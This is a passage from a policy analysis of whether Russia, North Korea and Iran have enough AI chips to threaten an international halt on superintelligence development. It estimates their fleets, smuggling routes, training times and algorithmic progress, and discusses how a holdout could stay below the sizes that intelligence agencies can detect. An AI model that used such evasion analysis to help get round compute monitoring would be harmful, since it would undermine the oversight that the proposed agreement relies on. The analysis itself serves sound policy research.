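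At Sber's annual AI Journey conference, President Vladimir Putin gave orders on 26 November 2026 to develop large and small nuclear power plants for AI. He also proposed a public-private scheme for building data centres quickly, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey*. Neither measure deals with the shortage of chips.

### GigaChat, YandexGPT and the state programme

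Sber and Yandex launched the large language models GigaChat and YandexGPT, respectively, in 2023. In November 2025 Sber released the weights of GigaChat Ultra-Preview, its largest model at the time, while still training it. A Sber executive said in Gazeta.Ru's *Сбер открыл доступ к серии своих передовых AI-разработок* (2025) that GigaChat had almost 20 million monthly users by then, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier.

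Sber followed with GigaChat 4 in November 2026. Sber says the model can work alone for several hours, complete more than a hundred steps and take in 2,000 to 2,500 pages of text at once. Anyone may download it, modify it and sell products based on it. A compact version with 37 billion parameters keeps the main features, according to Sostav's *«Сбер» представил GigaChat 4*.

ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* reports that in Sber's own tests, GigaChat 4 beat the Chinese model Qwen 3.5 in Russian-language conversation, by 86 points to 82, and tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in general tasks at 87. Sber compared it with Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Russian models did less well in late 2025 on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.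 The best one ranked 25th, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to To Vima. That ranking predates GigaChat 4, so the gap may have narrowed, but Sber's scores are not independent evidence that it has.

Sources also disagree about whether Russian companies train their own models or adapt Chinese ones. This matters for a ban because a developer who trains a large model from scratch needs far more compute and learns much more. T-Bank, a private bank, openly builds on Alibaba's Qwen and says this cuts costs by up to 90%. The Russia Program says that Sber's and Yandex's models from 2024 and 2025 reportedly started from Chinese ones too, and argues that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch. However, CNews' *«Сбер» выложил в открытый доступ линейку передовых российских нейросетевых моделей* (2025) reported that Sber described its Ultra-Preview model as created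 from scratch.

The Russia Program's general claim is probably too strong for a country with thousands of H100-equivalents, though it may well hold for every company except the two or three largest. Outsiders can partly check Sber's claim by comparing its published weights with those of Chinese models. Even if Sber trained its models from scratch, it could still have borrowed heavily from published Chinese designs.

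The government has backed these efforts with a programme for "sovereign" models, which Russia itself controls. In November 2025 Putin called for a national headquarters to coordinate domestic models, data centres and local power supplies, according to tportal's *Rusija kasni za SAD-om i Kinom, ali ne odustaje*, which relayed a Reuters report. He also said that the security and intelligence services should use only Russian models, to keep data in the country. In July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the country's first comprehensive AI law. It gives preference in state purchasing to "trusted" models, which must pass security checks and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

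On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy, which runs to 2036, and adopting a national action plan. According to Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026), he said Russia was betting on sovereign foundation models and would keep developing them. He wanted to avoid a situation in which someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working, and he warned that models trained on foreign values could pass those values on to millions of people without their noticing.

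The same speech gave little sign that Russia is racing to build the most powerful possible system. Putin said that owning the latest AI does not guarantee technological superiority, and he stressed using AI more widely across the economy. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he also said that frontier models keep getting more expensive and told banks to consider the risk of lending to projects that might not succeed commercially. A government about to stake its future on superintelligence would have a reason to play down such doubts. But a public speech is weak evidence about secret programmes, and a country can change its plans faster than it can acquire chips.

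### Who is left to do the research

Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and did not return. Anna Fedosova, an entrepreneur in Prague who used to work in the Russian tech sector, told the Wall Street Journal that she estimated 70% to 80% of the most talented AI workers had gone. Her estimate is one emigrant's impression, and people who left may overestimate how many others did. Putin points instead to Russian researchers who are among the most cited in the field.

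In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames Russia's poor position in AI more on weak property rights and courts than on sanctions, and notes that the most successful Russian-founded technology companies now operate abroad. His main example is Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, which has a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with computing power. Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product, mainly for the state sector.

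*The Kremlin*, a survey by the Indian think tank Gateway House, gives a more favourable assessment. It credits the state with using tax exemptions, grants and part-ownership of companies to build a working AI industry under the heaviest sanctions on any major economy. It also counts ALTAI, a brain-inspired Russian chip, as part of a sovereign supply running "from chips to foundation models". Such chips are meant to recognise patterns using little power, and they do not replace GPUs in training language models.

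The two accounts agree more than they seem to, because Russia can supply its own government and citizens with usable AI but is not close to the frontier. Adoption is probably less widespread than Russian companies suggest. Gateway House cites Sber's claim that more than 52% of large organisations are introducing AI, but *Распространение ИИ в организациях разной величины* (HSE ISSEK, 2026), from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, found that 14.9% of organisations with more than 500 employees use it, and 4.8% of all organisations. "Introducing" may include trials, which would explain part of the gap.

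### What research papers reveal about North Korea

Machine learning papers often state which chips the researchers used. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, a state think tank, used these disclosures to study North Korea's hardware. Its June 2026 report examined AI papers published in international journals from 2023 to 2026 by researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and other institutions. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) summarised the report's findings in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, drawing on South Korean press reports.

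The papers mentioned Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre card, and its RTX 2070. One project used the Snapdragon 820, a smartphone processor from the American company Qualcomm. American export controls forbid direct sales of all three to North Korea, so the Institute suspected that they came through the second-hand market or other countries. It concluded that North Korea has at least laboratory-scale servers and consumer graphics cards, but did not claim that the country has large AI infrastructure.

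By the conversion above, a server with eight P100s is worth about 0.17 of an H100, so a hundred such servers would barely exceed the 16-H100 limit. A paper that names a card does not show how many its authors had. Nor does it prove that the card was in North Korea, since the authors may have worked with foreign colleagues or run the experiment while studying abroad.

The method can also miss a lot. Hacking units and weapons designers have no reason to publish, and the Institute's researchers read only international journals, although North Korean scientists also write for domestic ones. North Korean researchers may also choose chips based more on the project than on the budget. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the Institute had already reported that year that they specialise in lightweight programs for face recognition,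 tracking and speech that need little power or data. Someone who designs software for a phone or a drone would test it on a phone chip even if a better one were available.

38 North, an American research group that monitors North Korea, has noted the lack of large data centres there. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts and would be hard to hide in a country short of electricity. A few hundred H100s would need less than half a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary building. Together, the papers and the lack of large data centres are strong evidence against a North Korean cluster of thousands of modern chips, but weak evidence against one of a few hundred.

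Besides limited hardware, North Korea has energy problems and a closed national network that produces little training data, according to the South Korean researcher 윤 (2025) in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*. The government is trying to partly make up for these shortages by sending people abroad. Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that students, interns and researchers were going to Russia and other countries, but that UN sanctions were a serious obstacle (The Moscow Times, 2025).

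North Korean scientists published 161 AI papers between 2017 and 2023, compared with roughly 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States, according to Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*. The researcher who compiled these figures warned that they leave out domestic journals and may understate the country's ability. Even if the true count were ten times higher, it would be well under 1% of the American total.

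### North Korea's chatbot

In 2026 North Korea showed its first official chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom", at a national IT exhibition in Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung University developed it with a smartphone maker, and a banner beside it announced a generative AI model in "our style", a phrase that North Korea uses for domestic products. The chatbot answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. A separate program sorts questions before they reach the model and can block those on forbidden subjects, such as politics. An on-screen notice tells users that they are fully responsible for the consequences of misusing the chatbot, according to *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026).

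38 North doubted that North Koreans had trained the Fountain of Wisdom chatbot's model from scratch. According to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, the group thought it more likely that they had adapted an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and that it ran on a closed domestic network. Some models of this kind run on a modest PC. 38 North based its conclusion on plausibility, because it was working from state television footage that revealed almost nothing about the hardware. Adapting a foreign model would take a small fraction of the compute needed to train one, and a laboratory could do it with a few old graphics cards. Fountain of Wisdom therefore shows that North Korea can use a modern language model, but it is hardly any evidence that the country can train one.

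### Iran

There is too little evidence on Iran to support a national chip count like the Russian one. Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran unveiled the country's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, in 2021, and officials gave its speed as 0.56 × 10^15 operations per second. If that figure came from the same sort of test as the Top500 results, Simorgh matched about 40 A100s, or 13 H100-equivalents. Iranian companies and laboratories may well own more GPUs than this in smaller, unannounced machines. Officials also presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, but a small team could build such a prototype on foreign open-weight models, so it does not help to estimate Iran's computing power.

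Iran has many engineers and a technology industry with some early successes. Kiselev writes that sanctions in the 2010s helped local companies build Iranian equivalents of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite seized the businesses and many founders gave up. If he is right, a government that wanted to build advanced AI would have to deal with its own elite seizing companies as well as the shortage of chips.

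Iran's government closed offices and schools to save power during electricity shortages in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that a large data centre would compete with homes and factories for power. Iran also has no known factory that can make advanced chips.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, so earlier information about its AI industry, including any chip count, would need checking again. In November 2026, the South Korean political scientist Kim wrote in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that "the war in Iran" had shown how useful Chinese civilian technology can be in battle. A data centre that survives a war undamaged is still useless without power, so any count of Iranian chips would also need to record whether they are running.

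Iran probably has more AI chips than North Korea, but this is inferred from its larger economy and its universities. It is unclear whether its number of chips is closer to North Korea's or to Russia's.

### Present uses that a ban would leave alone

The three governments already use AI in policing, weapons, hacking and propaganda. Most of this work needs far less compute than a ban would restrict. One RTX 2070 running for a month at half its peak speed performs about 2 × 10^19 operations, one five-hundredth of the Monitored Threshold. That is enough to train a useful program for recognising faces or tracking vehicles. The MIRI draft would let a laboratory do this without asking permission, and keep using any existing model.

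Police surveillance falls almost entirely into this category. The state defence corporation Rostec owns 12.5% of the Russian company NTechLab, which supplies facial recognition to most of Russia's regions, according to Gateway House. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iran had used facial recognition and drones to enforce its dress code for women. North Korea's smartphone controls need hardly any AI. The phones take automatic screenshots and mark files so that the authorities can trace who shared them, according to experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025).

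The same is true of weapons that identify their own targets. Ukrainian officers reported in 2025 finding an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for running AI in robots, in a downed Russian drone of Iranian design. In May 2026 North Korea said for the first time that it had put AI into the guidance of its tactical cruise missiles, which can reach the Seoul area, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *קים ג'ונג און מצטרף לטרנד*. South Korean analysts judged that engineers had added automatic target recognition to existing digital navigation. The claim comes from state media, which have an interest in exaggerating, but the upgrade the analysts described is modest.

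North Korea clearly intends to continue developing AI. A five-year defence plan from February 2026 calls for unmanned weapons with AI. In June, researchers at Kim Chaek University of Technology presented work in Russia on spotting small objects in aerial images, according to Albeu's *Koreja e Veriut nxjerr chatbotin e parë me AI*, which relayed a Radio Free Asia analysis. Kim argues that such selective uses can threaten South Korea even though the North cannot develop advanced models. A ban on superintelligence would not address that threat, so South Korea would need other agreements or defences.

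Hacking depends more on other people's models. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that North Korean IT workers had used commercial AI services to write code, hide their identities and complete technical work for foreign employers. A company can close such accounts when it finds them, but it can't cut off hackers who run a model on their own computers. Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korean military intelligence, has assembled tools for running models locally, which it can use to search stolen documents without sending them to an outside service, according to 24 Kanal's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ*. A ban on training could not remove models that hackers already have.

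OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had closed accounts that influence campaigns from Russia, Iran and other countries were using to write and translate articles and comments. Those campaigns can switch to open-weight models, and the Russian ones can also use GigaChat.

A ban would still affect hacking and propaganda indirectly. North Korea's hackers benefit whenever a foreign company publishes a better model, and a halt would prevent new models above the Strict Threshold. North Korea would keep the tools it has but would no longer get better ones from abroad every few months.

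If Sber needed more than 10^24 FLOP to train a successor to GigaChat, Russia would have to give up the project to join the halt. Sber could keep selling GigaChat 4, but could retrain it only within the limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models. Putin has promised to keep developing sovereign foundation models, and this is the one part of the three countries' current AI work that a ban would clearly restrict. The security services could still use Russian models, but Russia would still depend on Chinese and American chips, and the gap between its models and the best foreign ones would stop changing.

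## How far that computing power could take them

Whether Russia's stock of chips, or North Korea's smaller one, could threaten a halt depends on how much training a dangerous model would take. Nobody knows how much that is. The Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a legal limit that MIRI deliberately set low, not an estimate of that amount. With 1,000 H100s, a state could break the legal limit in under a month but would need three decades to repeat the largest training run that outsiders have estimated. Better algorithms would shorten that time, perhaps to a few years.

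### Training times for three fleets

The time a training run takes is

T = F / (N × s × u)

where F is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed and u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. With s = 10^15 operations per second and u = 0.5, a fleet of 1,000 H100s performs 5 × 10^17 operations a second. It completes 10^24 in 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

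| Fleet | 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 231 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |

Russia has an estimated 1,500 to 6,800 H100-equivalents. If it could gather them in one place, it would reach the Strict Threshold in 3 to 15 days and repeat Grok 4's training run in 5 to 21 years.

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, had the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in mid-2026. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so larger runs may have gone unnoticed. Frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July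 2025, the largest run is now about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the times in the last column should all be ten times as long.

The growth in training compute may not have continued. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Even so, the leading models are far above the proposed limit. Epoch AI counted Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model past 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

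The formula leaves out memory, the links between chips, and breakdowns. A chip waiting for data from its neighbours does no work, and when one fails, the run may have to restart from the last saved copy. DeepSeek-V3's final run provides a check on how much this matters. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Scher and colleagues put the run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, or 30% of the assumed peak, where the formula uses 50%. A fleet of 1,000 would have needed 116 days, not the 69 the formula predicts. DeepSeek's engineers were very skilled, and a team with mixed chips at scattered sites would probably do worse.

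Using lower-precision numbers would shorten the time needed. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the MIRI draft counts each operation the same either way. Scher and colleagues therefore calculate that 16 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in two years, rather than the four it would take at 10^15 operations per second per chip.

Companies also use a great deal of computing power before the final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that they need many experiments before they commit to a long and costly run, the Transformer article reports. A state could skip most of these experiments by copying published methods, but not if it wanted to go beyond them.

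A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't stop a country from breaking the legal limit, since a few hundred H100s could exceed it within a few months. The resulting model would probably matter little in itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which anyone can download, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the Strict Threshold, and Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger from 2025 algorithms. But their draft would presume that any unauthorised run above the limit was aimed at superintelligence, so even a project with no chance of reaching it could lead to a confrontation.

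### How fast the requirement falls

The MIRI draft takes its rate of algorithmic progress, at which the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, and assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who also estimates these rates, has argued that this assumption could make the result much too high or too low.

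Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test scores. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. They then related ability to training compute, F:

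C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, four from each of three generations of its Llama series. On average, k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

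The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The three Llama generations separately give 5×, 4× and 20× a year, and the full uncertainty range is 1× to 50×. The researchers were suspicious of the highest result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft, has since found much faster algorithmic progress than the 3× a year the draft uses. For each score level on a widely used index of test scores, Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, fitted a trend line through the models that reached that level with the least compute over time. The compute needed fell 16× a year on the median line and 57× a year on a weighted average. The method is noisy, with lines for single levels ranging from about 2× to 30,000× a year. Scher expected 20× overall for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between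 2× and 200×.

One example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appeared about seven and a half months after Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-72B, beat it on tests and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. But readers objected that companies increasingly tailor models to the tests, and that newer models "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher accepted that the first was an important limitation but thought the second mattered less.

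Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares all these estimates and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but warns that the guess might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical. It cites a recent model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, at a six-hundredth of the training cost. Over six and a half years, that is less than 3× a year, and some of the saving came from cheaper chips.

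Small differences in how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls each year become large over a few years. Training a model of Grok 4's size in 100 days takes about 116,000 H100s today. If the compute needed for the same ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, to about 480 H100s.

| Yearly fall in compute | How researchers got it | H100s needed after five years |
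|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2,100 |
| 3× | Statistical fit to models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 480 |
| 6× | Test scores on one scale, with k measured on 12 Llama models | 15 |
| 10× | Informal best guess for all training | 1 |
| 16× | Cheapest model at each test score, 2023 to 2025 | Less than 1 |

The lowest rows are hard to believe as forecasts. A single H100 does not have enough memory to hold the largest current models. A rate researchers measured over two years, while companies were discovering how to train reasoning models, may not last for five years. The faster rates also measure catching up with an ability someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

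### What a small fleet could discover

Whether a holdout could produce this progress alone depends on where the progress comes from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they cut compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 implied by the separate gains. Even with a generous allowance for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023 was under 100×, while the 2024 estimate for the same period was 22,000×.

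Their explanation is that some methods help only in large training runs. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP about a twenty-sixth, according to Epoch AI's account of the experiments. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes become more valuable with scale.

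This conclusion about 10^23 FLOP is a long extrapolation from tests of runs up to about 10^18 FLOP. The tests also left out improvements made after pre-training. But if the conclusion holds, states with little compute get less out of each new method and are badly placed to find the next one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that might cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. A laboratory would have to test such a method at many scales to know how much compute it saves, and one test at 10^25 FLOP would occupy 1,000 H100s for 231 days. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and running its models.

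DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that advanced the field despite a shortage of chips. The final training run for its V3 model used about a tenth as many chip-hours as Meta's run for Llama 3.1-405B. But DeepSeek's most important innovations worked best at scale, and it had far more chips than North Korea or Iran probably has.

A ban on research would therefore slow the trend mostly by stopping the laboratories with the largest fleets of chips, whose discoveries a holdout would otherwise copy. Scher and colleagues warn that without such a ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be morally undesirable. Their draft would allow monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of banned research.

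MIRI concedes that in the extreme case a holdout's own research could cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, though it says this would take many years. MIRI gives no calculation for that judgement, but the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues support it. They found a gain of under 100× in eleven years, which is at most about 1.5× a year. Russia could run much larger experiments than they did, so it might do somewhat better.

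A holdout could get round this limit with better training data or with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a bigger "teacher" model. Epoch AI says better data may account for much of what looks like algorithmic progress. Preparing data doesn't always take many chips, though the leading companies spend billions on it. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the compute. Distillation could bring a holdout close to the best model it had access to, but it would stop helping at that point because a halt would end the supply of better teachers.

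A more troubling possibility is a fundamentally different way of building AI that needs little compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not withstand such a discovery. Having few chips would not hold back whoever found it, but these three states have no obvious advantage in looking for it.

### Running a model

Running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, and a state can do it with chips that are inadequate for frontier training. Suppose a model performs 10^12 operations to produce one token (a fragment of a word) and its chips reach a tenth of their peak speed. One H100 then produces 100 tokens a second, enough for two copies that each write 50. A fleet of 1,000 H100s, which would need 32 years to train a model like Grok 4, could run about 2,000 copies of such a model continuously.

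Running a large model takes memory as well as speed. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 holds 80. A state would need nine H100s to load the model, or 84 of the RTX 2070 gaming cards that appear in North Korean papers. The gaming cards would spend most of their time passing data to one another. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares chips for running models by their memory and the links between them, as well as their speed. The MIRI draft would leave up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and these could hold 1,280 gigabytes, nearly twice what DeepSeek-V3 fills.

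The cost of running models is falling too. Scher cites research that found the price of a given level of test performance dropping 5× to 10× a year, with about 3× of that due to better algorithms. Some harmful uses are already cheap. In one paper Scher cites, language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. A limit on training compute restricts reasoning models less than it restricted earlier models, because an owner can get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer.

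Inspectors would find it harder to police how models are run than how they are trained. Training requires chips to exchange far more data, so slow links between chips can leave a data centre able to run models but useless for training them. But inspectors who know that a data centre is only running models would still not know what the models are doing, and countries outside the agreement would not be inspected at all. The MIRI draft leaves existing models alone because, as of August 2025, none seemed capable enough to advance superintelligence research substantially just by running. Once such a model existed, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be more invasive.

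### If AI did the research

Scarce computing power would constrain a holdout less if it had a model able to do AI research, because it could run thousands of copies of it instead of hiring researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the extreme case, in which AI systems improve their own software, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates without any new hardware. If that is possible, limits on chips would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

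Economists of AI express the condition for this as a number, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies training efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, the process speeds up, and if it is below 1, it fades out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's review finds two flaws in them, with opposite effects on r. They assume progress of 3× a year, and a faster rate would raise r. They also count gains that came from training on more compute as the result of research, and correcting this would lower r. After the review, its author considered such an explosion less likely than before, but still put the chance of something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Progress on that scale would cut the 116,000 H100s needed for a model like Grok 4 to about one.

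Compute also limits automated researchers, which need chips both to run and to test their ideas. A small state would have to split its chips between the two. With 1,000 H100s, it could run 2,000 automated researchers and have no chips left for experiments, or run 1,000 and give them 500 chips to share. A leading company could give the same researchers a hundred times as much compute for experiments. Automated researchers would help the state most in work that needs few experiments, such as improving data or finding flaws in published code.

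The timing of a halt therefore matters a great deal. If it began after someone had built a model that could automate AI research, a holdout would need only a copy of that model and enough chips to run it.

### Short and long halts

All of this depends on how much compute superintelligence would take, which remains unsettled despite attempts to calculate it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives only an upper bound on the compute that transformative AI would need, so Epoch shifted the results downwards by a rule of thumb. Ajeya Cotra's forecast originally put the median date for such AI around 2050, which may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

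Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and is not a superintelligence, which gives a rough lower bound on the computing power needed to build one with its developers' methods. The requirement might be a hundred or ten thousand times higher with those methods, or lower with better ones.

The uncertainty matters less than one might expect. No government would start a 32-year training run, because it would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms and training later. Epoch AI has estimated the longest sensible training run from a similar trade-off. If a run would take T years today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a state that waits w years finishes after

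w + T / g^w

years. The total is smallest when the run itself lasts 1 / ln(g) years, which is about eleven months at 3× a year. The table gives the shortest total time for a fleet of 1,000 H100s, in years.

| Compute needed with 2025 methods | 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 20 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 31 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

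If the requirement is 100 times larger, reaching it takes about four more years at 3× progress a year, but more than eleven at 1.5×. The rate of progress therefore matters at least as much as the unknown requirement, and governments can influence only the rate. The 3× and 6× columns apply if large laboratories keep publishing improvements. Under an effective research ban, the 1.5× column is probably more realistic.

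A two-year halt would be fairly safe from a holdout of this size. Even if a model of Grok 4's scale were dangerous, which it evidently is not, the holdout could not match it in that time at any of these rates. But in ten years, a holdout could finish a run equivalent to 5 × 10^28 FLOP at 3× a year, or 5 × 10^30 FLOP at 6× a year. On these figures, even a successful research ban would not make it safe to ignore a holdout with little computing power for the decades that MIRI's halt might last, unless the computing requirement turned out to be very high.

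Finding the holdout's chips would also become harder over time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If the fleet needed to train a model of Grok 4's ability in 100 days shrank threefold each year, it would fall from 116,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000 in a little over two years, to 1,000 in about four and to 100 in about six and a half. The coalition could respond by tightening its limits. The head of the Technical Body could lower the thresholds at once for thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree to them. The lower thresholds would bind members, but the coalition would still have to find a non-party's cluster itself.

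AI chips usually have a useful life of only a few years, so a state that couldn't replace them might have very few left by the time algorithms had improved enough. The table assumes a constant 1,000 chips, which would require a steady supply of replacements during a long halt. Having more chips would help most if research had slowed. If algorithms improved 3× a year, ten times as many chips would bring the finish forward by about two years, compared with nearly six years if they improved 1.5× a year.

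## Ways around a shortage of chips

Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot make advanced AI chips, but they can buy chips and use models made elsewhere. Russia has imported thousands of Nvidia chips through India and is asking China for more. North Korea has had more visible success at stealing money and placing workers in foreign companies than at importing hardware. Very little is publicly known about what Iran buys.

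A state needs only a few chips to run a downloaded or stolen model. To go beyond that model's abilities, the state has to run experiments and train new models, which takes many chips for years. A halt could probably survive a holdout with a good copy of a 2026 model, but a holdout with a steady supply of chips would be a much greater danger to it.

### Western chips through third countries

The largest documented delivery to Russia went through Mumbai. *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses trade records to trace 1,111 Dell servers, worth $300 million, that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences exported to Russia between April and August 2024. The specifications available for 998 of them list Nvidia H100s. This type of server holds eight GPUs, so the 998 would contain about 8,000 H100s. The average price of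 $260,000 per server is consistent with this estimate, since eight H100s cost about $250,000.

The 8,000 imported H100s alone exceed the earlier estimate of 1,500 to 6,800 H100-equivalents for all of Russia in March 2025. That estimate came from an industry count of 10,000 GPUs, which could include at most 5,400 H100s in addition to the prewar machines. Either the count missed about 2,600 of the imported chips, perhaps because they went to the armed forces, or the buyers resold them abroad. If all 8,000 stayed in Russia and the prewar machines still run, the country has at least 9,400 H100-equivalents. Working as a single cluster, the 8,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's training run.

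Shreya broke no Indian law. Most of the servers came from Malaysia, and the Russian buyers were two little-known trading companies, I.S. and Main Chain. Shreya switched to them after the United States sanctioned an earlier customer, Lanprint, in 2023, Tom's Hardware reported in *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia*. Shreya and a second company at the same Mumbai address exported $434 million of restricted technology to Russia between February 2022 and the autumn of 2024.

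Estimates of the rest of the trade vary widely. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found just over €100 million of Nvidia products in customs data since February 2022, according to LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026). That is much less than Shreya's $300 million in five months, possibly because a Dell server with Nvidia chips counts as a Dell product. The Russian analysts TAdviser valued the country's 2025 market for AI accelerators at 62.7 billion roubles, about $830 million, as Tom's Hardware reported in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*. Nvidia cards made up 84% of units sold, and the most popular was the RTX 4060, a gaming card about as fast as the RTX 2070s in North Korean papers.

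Even if most of the cards sold are cheap, expensive chips can account for most of the money. If a quarter of the $830 million had gone on H100s at twice the usual price, Russian customers would have bought about 3,300 of them in 2025. The share and the price are assumptions, but the calculation shows that Russia could be adding thousands of modern chips a year without outsiders noticing.

China is Russia's main source of parts. China and Hong Kong supplied about 22% of Russia's imports of GPUs and other advanced parts in 2021 and 92% in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data that To Vima republished. The analysis probably leaves out complete servers, including the largest known delivery of AI chips, Shreya's $300 million shipment from India. If that shipment were part of the 8% that came from elsewhere, Russia's total would have been at least $3.75 billion, which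 is unlikely in a year when such imports were 84% below their prewar level.

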